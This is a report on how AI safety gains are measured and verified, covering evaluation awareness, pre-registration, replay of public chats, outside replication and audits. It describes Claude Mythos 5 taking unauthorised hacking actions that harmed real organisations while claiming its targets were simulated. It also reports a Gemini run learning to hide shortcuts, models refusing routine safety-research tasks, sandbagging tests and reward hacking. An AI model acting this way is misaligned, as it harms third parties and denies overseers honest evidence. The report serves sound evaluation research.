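How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how well it can recognise one. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of conversations when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers could not read its reasoning and did not ask it to compare transcripts.

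Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A model judge flagged a few conversations, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. This is encouraging for the scenarios they tried, though a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it will not be caught could have passed.

Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 also often refused to help with the simulated safety research. The team saw two similar refusals from Sonnet 4.5 during their real work, one of them on a string-formatting task. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the refusals were not just a reaction to the test.

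### What a 96% suspicion rate implies

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that suspects a test might have behaved well anyway. It may consider the possibility and dismiss it, or believe it is being tested and not change its behaviour. Souly and colleagues often saw models mention a test and then carry on as though the situation were real. But the figure means that the test provides very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If only 4% of runs are free of suspicion, a tester would need about 7,500 runs to collect the 299 suspicion-free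 runs that certify against a harm rate of 1%.

Models might have recognised the test even in those runs, because a model can reach a conclusion without writing it down. The Institute's researchers also gave models mathematics problems to solve without showing any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

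Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for cases in which treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the choices became safer or by how much. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the safety scores without knowing both.

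Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse, since a model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to do harm. In July 2026, the Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

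XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. Repeating the exercise in more simulations would not settle the disagreement if the newer models recognised all of them. A more useful experiment would keep the task the same, vary how realistic the surroundings are, and check whether the improvement shrinks as the models become less suspicious that they are being tested.

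### Fewer admissions, more shortcuts

Many of these studies rely on what models write in their reasoning, and training can change the writing without improving the behaviour. Google found an example by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who measured the problem by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked.

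The solutions gave the opposite result. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which found that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

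In a comparable Google run, the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Two laboratories could build completely different tasks and still miss this reversal if both scored only the reasoning and neither checked the finished work. Tests for evaluation awareness could have the same problem. If a developer penalised a model for writing "this may be a test", the model might write it less often but still recognise tests just as well.

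### Real conversations as the second environment

Data from real use offers a way to avoid models recognising tests, because the requests come from people who want something done. OpenAI checks new models against its own recent traffic, which outsiders cannot see. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether public conversations would work nearly as well. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models of the time and agreed to have their chats released.

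Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer. A model judge checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure, such as hateful content, made-up facts and false claims to have finished a job. The researchers then compared each failure's rate in these answers with its rate in private ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

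On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 3.6, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Some failures were around ten thousand times as common as others, so the public data were accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. The errors were larger than those of estimates from OpenAI's own earlier traffic, but less than twice as large.

For a safety intervention, the size of the error matters less than whether it is the same before and after training. Sheahan and Carroll have some evidence on this. Within each kind of failure, they ranked five models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. That is far better than chance, but with so few models, two versions could still easily be ranked in the wrong order.

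The old conversations could also reveal a new fault. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its search tool as a calculator, which OpenAI named calculator hacking. It did this about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though users in 2023 could not have designed their questions to expose it.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large on the six kinds of failure most connected with agentic work as on the others. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. A test based on WildChat would therefore be a weak check on the office assistant, which mostly edits files.

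Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was concentrated in particular failures, and the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations and asked a judge to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of these models had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The four benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues compared had agreed far less. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Newer models also tended to do better on both methods, which could by itself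 explain much of the agreement. These results don't show that the two methods would agree about the effect of a single intervention.

### What observation lacks

Replaying old conversations allows a proper comparison because M₀ and M₁ can answer the same messages, which is usually not possible when monitoring a released product. Suppose the company releases its retrained office assistant in April, and the share of falsified reports falls from 0.4% in March to 0.2%. The training may have worked, or there may have been less to falsify once the quarterly reports were finished. Assigning customers at random to the old and new versions would distinguish between these explanations, but the company would knowingly give some customers the less safe model.

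Measuring a change in a rare failure takes a very large sample, even with a control group. Showing that training has halved a failure rate from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 470,000 conversations with each model, according to the formula for statistical power. That is nearly five times as many as Sheahan and Carroll replayed. The most serious harms may not appear in the logs at all, and it would be unacceptable to let a few hundred attacks on power grids happen in order to measure whether a safeguard had reduced them. Developers still have to build tests for these harms, and models recognise these tests most easily.

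An observer may also lack the information to notice a failure. In the office test, the scorer has the sales ledger and can see that a figure is false. In real use, the judge may see only the report, so a model that became better at hiding its changes would look more honest.

An outside laboratory can replay WildChat but, unlike OpenAI, can't check the result against private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to run this check on newer public collections, gathered with users' consent and including long sessions with tools. Outsiders could then run M₀ and M₁ on realistic office work, with some idea of how large the errors were, without reading anybody's private conversations.

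## Pre-registration: fixing the test before seeing the result

Outside testers who replay old conversations through M₀ and M₁ must choose which conversations to use, which model judge to trust and how large an improvement to call a success. If they choose after seeing the results, they can unintentionally make useless training look effective. Pre-registration prevents this by having them file a dated copy of their choices with a third party before they see any results.

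### How a search produces a gain

Suppose the office team tries 20 versions of its honesty training. None of them does anything, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

In a two-sided test, only half of the false alarms would point towards an improvement, but the chance of getting at least one of these would still be about 40%. Versions that share most of their training data would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers both figures somewhat.

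A reader who knew about all 20 versions could demand a stricter standard. If each had to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, the chance of any false success would be below 5%. But a paper that describes only the successful version gives readers no reason to ask for this.

A held-out environment would normally reveal that a winning version is useless, since a useless version has only a 5% chance of passing there too. This protection holds only for the first attempt. If the team keeps changing the training and retaking the hospital test until it passes, useless training has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The real risk is probably higher, because the team learns something about the test from each failure.

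Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe the same mistake among researchers who train models to forecast outcomes. If researchers adjust a model after a disappointing score on the final test and then test it again, they no longer have an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students in machine learning what they would do after such a score. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, although all six had just used a registration form meant to prevent this.

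The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of attempts. Hofman and colleagues give the example of researchers predicting how far social media posts would spread. The researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, because very few posts get that many. When they predicted the number of reposts from the same data, they could explain only about 35% of the variation. Someone who ran both analyses might well publish only the first. The office team has a similar choice between counting altered figures and counting misleading covering notes.

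### Cheap runs and many defensible choices

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on the behaviour of AI models are unusually vulnerable to this kind of search. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. A standard machine learning benchmark is cheap to rerun, but its questions and scoring rule are fixed. Researchers who study a model's behaviour can vary the prompt, model version, randomness settings, number of retries and treatment of refusals, and each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies. Readers of the paper usually can't tell how many combinations the researchers tried.

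To illustrate the problem, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. For example, people asked whether a tower is taller than 900 metres will probably guess a greater height than people asked whether it is taller than 90. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 specifications. Each specification produced an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards it. In people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, it ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

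A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families that all show a human-like effect and present them as evidence that the effect is general. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness. The same could happen with safety training if a developer tried it in ten environments and reported only the three where it worked.

The range overstates the problem in one respect, because anchors may really influence some models more than others, so not all of the variation comes from arbitrary choices. The extremes also don't show how often a researcher who picked one specification in advance would be misled. But a reader can't judge a single result from such an experiment without knowing what else the researcher tried.

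Vaccaro's proposed registration form covers the history of an experiment as well as the plan. Researchers state how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. They include the exact text of each prompt, name exact model versions, and fix the output limits and number of retries. If a model judge scores the answers, they fix its version and instructions too, and say how they will handle refusals and garbled answers. They also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for success, and label everything else exploratory. Anyone who plans to check several models or wordings must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

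The plan can depend on early results if the rule for responding to them is registered in advance. For example, a laboratory could register that it will strengthen the incentive to cheat if the untreated model misbehaves in fewer than 5% of pilot runs. This would let it avoid a floor effect without adjusting the test to suit the retrained model.

### Registered reports, and the evidence from other sciences

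A pre-registration needs only a dated record of the plan. In a registered report, other researchers review the plan before the experiment, and the journal or conference accepts the paper based on that plan. This gives null results a fair chance of publication, which pre-registration alone can't ensure. But registered reports are harder to organise because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for each plan.

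Medical researchers registered clinical trials long before most other scientists registered their studies. Psychologists adopted the practice in response to a run of failed replications. In a large 2015 replication project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

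NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. The organisers used "pre-registration" to mean what most other fields call a registered report. Hofman and colleagues then proposed a lighter procedure with two dated forms. Researchers complete the first before training, to fix the question, the data, the measure of success and the comparisons. They complete the second once the model is finished but before they test it, to record its final settings, any changes of plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. This would suit safety training, because a team that can't know at the start which version it will end up with could register the claim first and the finished model later.

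The six students tried this procedure on a real dataset about depression in teenagers. Hofman and colleagues think several of them would otherwise have tried two ways of framing the problem and kept the one with the better score. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Five saw benefits in the procedure, though several worried about the extra time or the loss of flexibility. Because the study had only six students and no comparison group, it offers evidence about how registration might work but doesn't measure how much it helps.

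According to Vaccaro, comparisons in psychology suggest that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. We would expect this if registration prevented selective reporting, but there are other explanations. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers who choose to register may already be more careful and open than others. They may also study different questions, such as doubtful effects that they want to check. In a registered report, the journal accepts the paper before the results are known, which could account for the extra null results even if the researchers worked as before. A funder could separate these explanations by requiring registration for a random half of its projects and comparing the results.

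### What happened to one registered plan

Gringras's study of scaffolds and safety scores is a useful example because its plan went wrong in several ways. Before collecting data, Gringras registered four hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and the two-point equivalence margin on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform.

One of the registered tests was meant to measure sycophancy, but its 500 questions asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular technical component. After some early data collection, Gringras used an addendum to replace them with questions in which a user's opinions put pressure on the model to agree. The original questions became a control for whether scaffolds disturb factual recall. The new questions were a random sample from a published collection, which left Gringras little room to pick ones that would give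 a better result.

The registration was more useful for scoring. It specified a model judge for the refusal questions, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule instead, and the two methods led to different exploratory findings. The current version uses the model judge, and readers can see from the registration that Gringras chose it before there were any results.

The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras has since corrected. Some of the others, such as adding a sixth model, look fairly harmless. Gringras also replaced the main statistical model and, because of a configuration error, gave the scaffolded models half the output length the plan specified.

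Gringras also reports the predictions that failed. Only one of four predictions about individual benchmarks held, and it concerned the sycophancy benchmark that Gringras added later. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, but the map-reduce scaffold lowered scores sharply. Without a registration, Gringras could easily have presented that drop as expected.

A separate registration covered a follow-up on how a scaffold's review instructions affect scores. Gringras had planned to use fresh questions, but all 600 were already in the main dataset. The analysis also left out the registered statistical tests, so Gringras presents these results as purely descriptive. Because the plan was registered, readers can see both departures from it.

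The main results also suggested the later comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Gringras froze the comparison's design before collecting the data but still labels it exploratory. This caution seems justified because Gringras gives public registration numbers for the other main experiments and none for this one. New data can fairly test an idea that came from old data, but here readers have to trust that the design was frozen first.

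### Freezing a method before its score

In their study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had AI agents freeze their methods one at a time. Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper without results, explaining the motivation, training objective, data and settings. The system stored this paper under a permanent identifier and later attached the same text to the score, so the agent could not invent a new rationale to fit the result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something different or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. If the agent edited the code, it needed a new approval.

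This procedure prevents agents from rewriting their reasons, but an agent could still search for a high score by freezing one method, seeing its score and then freezing another. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a complete record. They report that each winning score is the best of roughly 150, so readers can allow for the upward bias. Human researchers would provide similar information by answering Vaccaro's questions about development history, but only if they had kept count.

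### Objections and replies

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue in which two invented philosophers debate preregistration for research on language processing. It assumes that reviewers approve each plan in advance, as in a registered report.

Registration may discourage exploration. Researchers who studied a multilingual model found that it transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and they could hardly have listed all such findings beforehand. If registration becomes a sign of quality, supervisors may steer their students towards safe, predictable hypotheses. The reply in the dialogue is that exploratory work needn't be registered. This seems sensible for safety research. Someone looking for new kinds of misbehaviour shouldn't have to predict them, but someone who claims to have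 removed one should be able to say what the evidence will look like.

People can also look at the data first and register afterwards. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers with one hypothesis about the heart and another about the brain. He sees that only the brain hypothesis fits, registers it and never mentions the other. Registering before data collection would prevent this, but most language researchers reuse existing datasets. A replication in a new environment has no results to look at until somebody runs the models, but the runs are so cheap that a laboratory could do them in secret before registering. The developer can prevent this by handing over the retrained model only after the laboratory has registered its plan.

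Søgaard and colleagues also suggest that registration could make selective analysis worse. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it works, but showing that it doesn't help requires ruling out every setting. Someone who has publicly predicted a success and then sees a null result may prefer to keep adjusting the analysis rather than do that extra work. This is a problem for an open-ended claim such as "this training can make models honest". It is less serious if the registration names the environment and the smallest gain that matters, because a large enough test can then give a clear negative answer. A second laboratory also has less reason to defend the prediction.

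Some researchers might register an idea just to claim it before rivals do. Registries reduce this risk by letting people keep a plan private until they are ready to publish. In any case, several laboratories independently testing the same safety claim would be welcome.

Vaccaro rejects the objection that registration is pointless when anybody can rerun the experiment for a dollar, arguing that the low cost makes it more necessary by removing the only obstacle to endless searching. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because others can repeat the final version but can't see the attempts that came before it.

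The strongest argument against requiring registration for every study is that rules against false positives also tend to prevent some true discoveries. Søgaard and colleagues think most mistakes in language research do little harm before somebody corrects them, so they would require registration only for confirmatory research where errors are dangerous, as in medical or legal applications. By this standard, a developer should register the test of any safety gain it will use to justify releasing a model, but need not register the first trial of an idea on a small model.

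### A sample registration

The hospital laboratory's first test was too small to rule out a gain of three points. Suppose the laboratory now plans a larger test. It might register the following:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The office team's training makes its model less likely to falsify or hide information in work records. |
| Scope | A failure will count against this claim, but not against the narrower claim about sales reports. The office team has agreed to this in writing. |
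| History | The first hospital test found 11 and 10 hidden doses in 100 runs each. We have written new scenarios and tried them only on the original model, in 50 pilot runs. |
| Original environment | We will run both models 200 times in the office test, and continue only if we find a statistically significant fall there. |
| New environment | The assistant updates patients' charts through a database, with no spreadsheets. The ward has a target for doses given on time, and a nurse has missed one. |
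| Outcome | The outcome is the share of runs in which the model hides the missed dose. A model judge will score full transcripts, and we attach its exact version and instructions. |
| Sample size | We will run each version of the model once on each of 2,000 different scenarios. We will not stop early or add runs. |
| Minimum effect | The smallest fall that matters is 3 percentage points. |
| Positive control | We will test the original model with an added instruction never to hide a missed dose. |
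| Negative control | We will test the original model after extra training on recipes. |
| Refusals | A refusal counts as an honest run, but the retrained model cannot succeed if it refuses at least 5 points more often than the original. |
| Success | The 95% confidence interval for the fall lies entirely above zero, and the measured fall is at least 3 points. |
| Failure | The whole confidence interval lies below 3 points. |
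| Inconclusive | Any other result is inconclusive. So is the whole test if the positive control does not meet the standard for success, or if the negative control does. |

If the original model hides the dose in about 11% of runs, useless training has about an 86% chance of being declared a failure in a test of this size. Training with a true gain of five points would succeed about 99% of the time, but with a true gain of exactly three points it would succeed only about half the time. A laboratory that cares about gains this small should choose a lower threshold and run more scenarios.

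The rule for failure also covers a gain that is real but too small. If the interval ran from 0.5 to 2.5 points, the training would almost certainly have had some effect, but the claim would fail because everyone had agreed beforehand that less than three points was not enough. The office team could argue for a lower threshold only in the next test.

If a public registration included the scenarios, the office team could train on them and spoil the test. The laboratory can keep the scenarios private and publish the plan with a cryptographic hash of the scenario file, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the scenarios, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to check that nobody has changed them.

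The plan may still contain a mistake. Suppose the laboratory discovers afterwards that the judge ignored messages to the next shift, where the model had often admitted the missed dose. The laboratory should report the registered result first and the corrected one second, and publish enough of the transcripts for readers to decide which to believe.

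## Who builds the second environment, and what it costs

The registered plan for the hospital test depends on somebody building the ward, paying for thousands of runs and persuading the office team to hand over both models. Such outside checks seem to be rare in alignment research. Navaie examined ten papers as a pilot for a larger registered survey. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about the internal workings of models and one about robustness. None referred to any outside check of its central claim, such as a replication, an audit or a red-team study.

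With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%, but Navaie reasonably concludes that the practice can't be common. Navaie coded the papers alone, in support of a proposal for more verification, so the full survey of at least 30 papers will have a second coder. The measure also misses checks published after a paper. Coding only the original paper on stories of well-behaved AI, for example, would miss OpenAI's later test of the method. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in some substance, so researchers seem much more willing to admit possible faults than to have outsiders look for them.

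### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

The Claude models were good at keeping secrets their instructions told them to protect, but jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made up more facts. Which company's models look safer on these tests depends on how the scorer treats a refusal.

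OpenAI learned less about its own models from Anthropic's tests than one might expect. It reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities, and that Anthropic's good results for o3 agreed with its internal findings. One weakness was that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The main novelty was that Anthropic also tested areas OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI's account may understate what the tests added, because a company has some reason to say it already knew about its published faults.

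The exercise also exposed errors in the tests. On one set of jailbreaks, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

Both companies compared finished models (M₁ in the earlier notation), and neither had the other's matching models from before a particular safety intervention (M₀). The exercise therefore shows that competitors can run each other's tests without much difficulty, but it didn't test whether any intervention produced its claimed gain.

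### Whether the builder matters

One of OpenAI's tests used conversations in which a user tries to make the model break its system instructions. Human red-teamers had found these conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the red-teamers had designed the attacks for its own models.

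The same procedure can produce an apparent safety gain when the intervention has no effect. Suppose the office team tries thousands of prompts on its original model and saves 100 on which the model lied. If the model lies half the time on each of these prompts, it would lie on about 50 of them in a second run. A retrained model that is no more honest would also lie on about 50, and the team would report that retraining had halved the number of lies.

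Running M₀ again on the saved prompts removes this illusion, but the comparison can still overstate the improvement because the team chose prompts that exploit M₀'s particular weaknesses. Retraining may have replaced those weaknesses with others that nobody has looked for. An outside builder who writes the scenarios without trying them on either model avoids both problems.

Outsiders can also be better attackers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests in the test. They built a custom scaffold that reused the pattern from one turn to the next. But OpenAI supplied the requests, so the Institute built the attack but not the whole environment.

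These cases show how the builder could affect a result, but not how large that influence usually is. Replications in the large psychology project found effects about half the original size, but that drop doesn't measure the builder's influence either. Successful studies are easier to publish, so even the original researchers would probably have found smaller effects if they had repeated their own work.

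Researchers could test directly whether the builder affects the results by having two teams each build a new environment for every intervention in a random set of safety interventions. One team would come from the intervention's developer and the other from outside, and both would work from the same written description of the behaviour. If the developers' environments consistently showed larger gains, the difference would be a fair estimate of the builder's effect.

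### What independence requires

SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological knowledge and checks related safeguards, has published the rules it works under. These rules expand on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio is describing its own compliance, so its account is better evidence of what evaluators think independence requires than of how well they achieve it.

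The evaluator has to control the design and the conclusions. SecureBio chooses its own methods, writes its own public reports and publishes them alongside the developer's. Developers see a draft and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusion. If an outside laboratory had no right to publish, it could find that the honesty training fails in the hospital, and the public might see only the office team's result.

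Money can also compromise an evaluator. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no funding. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the result. This policy prevents the most direct kind of financial influence, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

The claims an evaluator can test depend on their access to the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, in which outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs, from grey-box access to some of a model's internals and white-box access to everything. It also describes de facto white-box access, a level between grey-box and white-box in which evaluators can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

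Black-box access is enough to measure a gain if the developer offers both M₀ and M₁, but often the public can use only M₁. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety fine-tuning, mainly to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Such a version could also serve as M₀ for the safety training as a whole, but not for a single component of it.

Deeper access can change how evaluators interpret a good score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to retraining or a blocked release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning.

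Evaluators also need private test items. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares scores on these with scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, those tasks have probably leaked. SecureBio also marks its tests with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. It gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train on individual failures.

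Some of OpenAI's recommendations for evaluators would fit a replication well. To compare two systems, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and amount of compute the same, and fix the scaffold or scaffolds in advance. To test a safeguard, they should give the simulated attacker the resources a real one would have. In one set of hacking exercises, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would underestimate a determined attacker.

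OpenAI also asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own coding agent. The request makes sense because customers use Codex, but laboratories that all use the same company's scaffold will share its faults. More importantly, a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. The guidance therefore applies to a claim that a filter resists attackers, but not directly to the office team's claim that its model is more honest.

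### What outside auditors would check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that are much broader than a second test. Auditors with access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims and examine its models, computer security, staff and decision-making. They describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice, and recommend AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

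Several of the paper's safeguards would make sense for replication too. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would define their own measures of success instead of checking the company's. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change, such as when the company updates the model. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out or support such audits, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in the outcome.

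Some outside auditing is about to begin in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates, but in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

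The controls cover matters such as whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring team and written standards without ever running a model. The published commitments don't require anyone to repeat a claimed safety gain in a new environment. The auditors might still make replication easier later, because companies will have had to work out how to give outsiders access.

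### The price of a second environment

In studies of automated researchers, Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on computing and model calls for 800 hours of work by AI agents, or roughly $22 an hour. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only the model calls that run the agent, while the $22 also covers the computing for the agents' experiments.

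The agents weren't necessarily cheaper overall than human researchers. Two people in Wen's group spent seven days tuning the earlier methods. If they worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time was worth $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost in total. But the agents got far better results for the money, at least on the original test.

The $18,000 covered the search but not the cost of building the test that scored it. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their datasets hard to exploit, but the agents still found shortcuts. The researchers think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and trying ideas to designing evaluations. That would make a replication requirement hard to meet, since most of the work is designing an evaluation.

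Here is a rough budget for the registered hospital test. The $150 rate is real, but the hours and the cost of each run are invented.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and building the ward and 2,000 scenarios | 320 hours | $48,000 |
| Checking the model judge, with two people reading each of 400 transcripts for ten minutes | 133 hours | $20,000 |
| Agreeing terms and getting access to the models | 40 hours | $6,000 |
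| Running and scoring 8,400 trials at 50 cents each | – | $4,200 |
| Analysis and report | 80 hours | $12,000 |
| Total | | $90,200 |

People's time makes up about 95% of the total cost. Halving the number of trials would save only $2,100 and make the result much less conclusive, so a laboratory that has already built the ward should rarely cut trials to save money. This would be different for long agentic tasks that cost tens of dollars each.

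If agents built the ward in the same number of hours at $4 an hour, the building cost would fall from $48,000 to $1,280 and the total would roughly halve. But a ward built by a language model may have the same blind spots as the model under test, and people would need to check it more carefully. Checking can change a result substantially. When METR, an independent evaluator, measured how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

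Waiting for replication can also do harm. Suppose customers ask the office assistant for 1,000 reports a month in quarters when sales have missed the target, and the honesty training really does cut falsification from 12% to 2%. Keeping the old model in use for six more weeks while outsiders test the new one would mean about 150 extra false reports. The company could avoid this by switching to the new model immediately and postponing only the claim. That wouldn't be safe if the company also planned to rely on the claim, for example by no longer having accountants check the reports.

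### Replacing the test

A private environment loses value with use because each result gives the developer a little information, even if nobody leaks a question. Wen and colleagues considered limiting how often their agents could submit answers, but this suppressed cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and exploited the test in the same ways. Human teams may be less persistent, but a laboratory should assume that it can use a private environment for only a few attempts by the same developer.

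The laboratory can reuse the ward to test other developers' interventions. In the invented budget, building the ward and checking the judge cost $68,000. Spread over ten interventions from different companies, this comes to $6,800 each, and the cost of each replication falls from about $90,000 to $29,000. The laboratory then has to replace the scenarios, and it may have to retest older models so that new scores are comparable with old ones. METR retested older models when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software.

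### Rerunning a model or repeating the training

The budget depends on the office team lending out its two trained models. To test whether the method works for anyone else, another laboratory has to train its own model, which requires the training data, the code, a suitable starting model and enough computing power.

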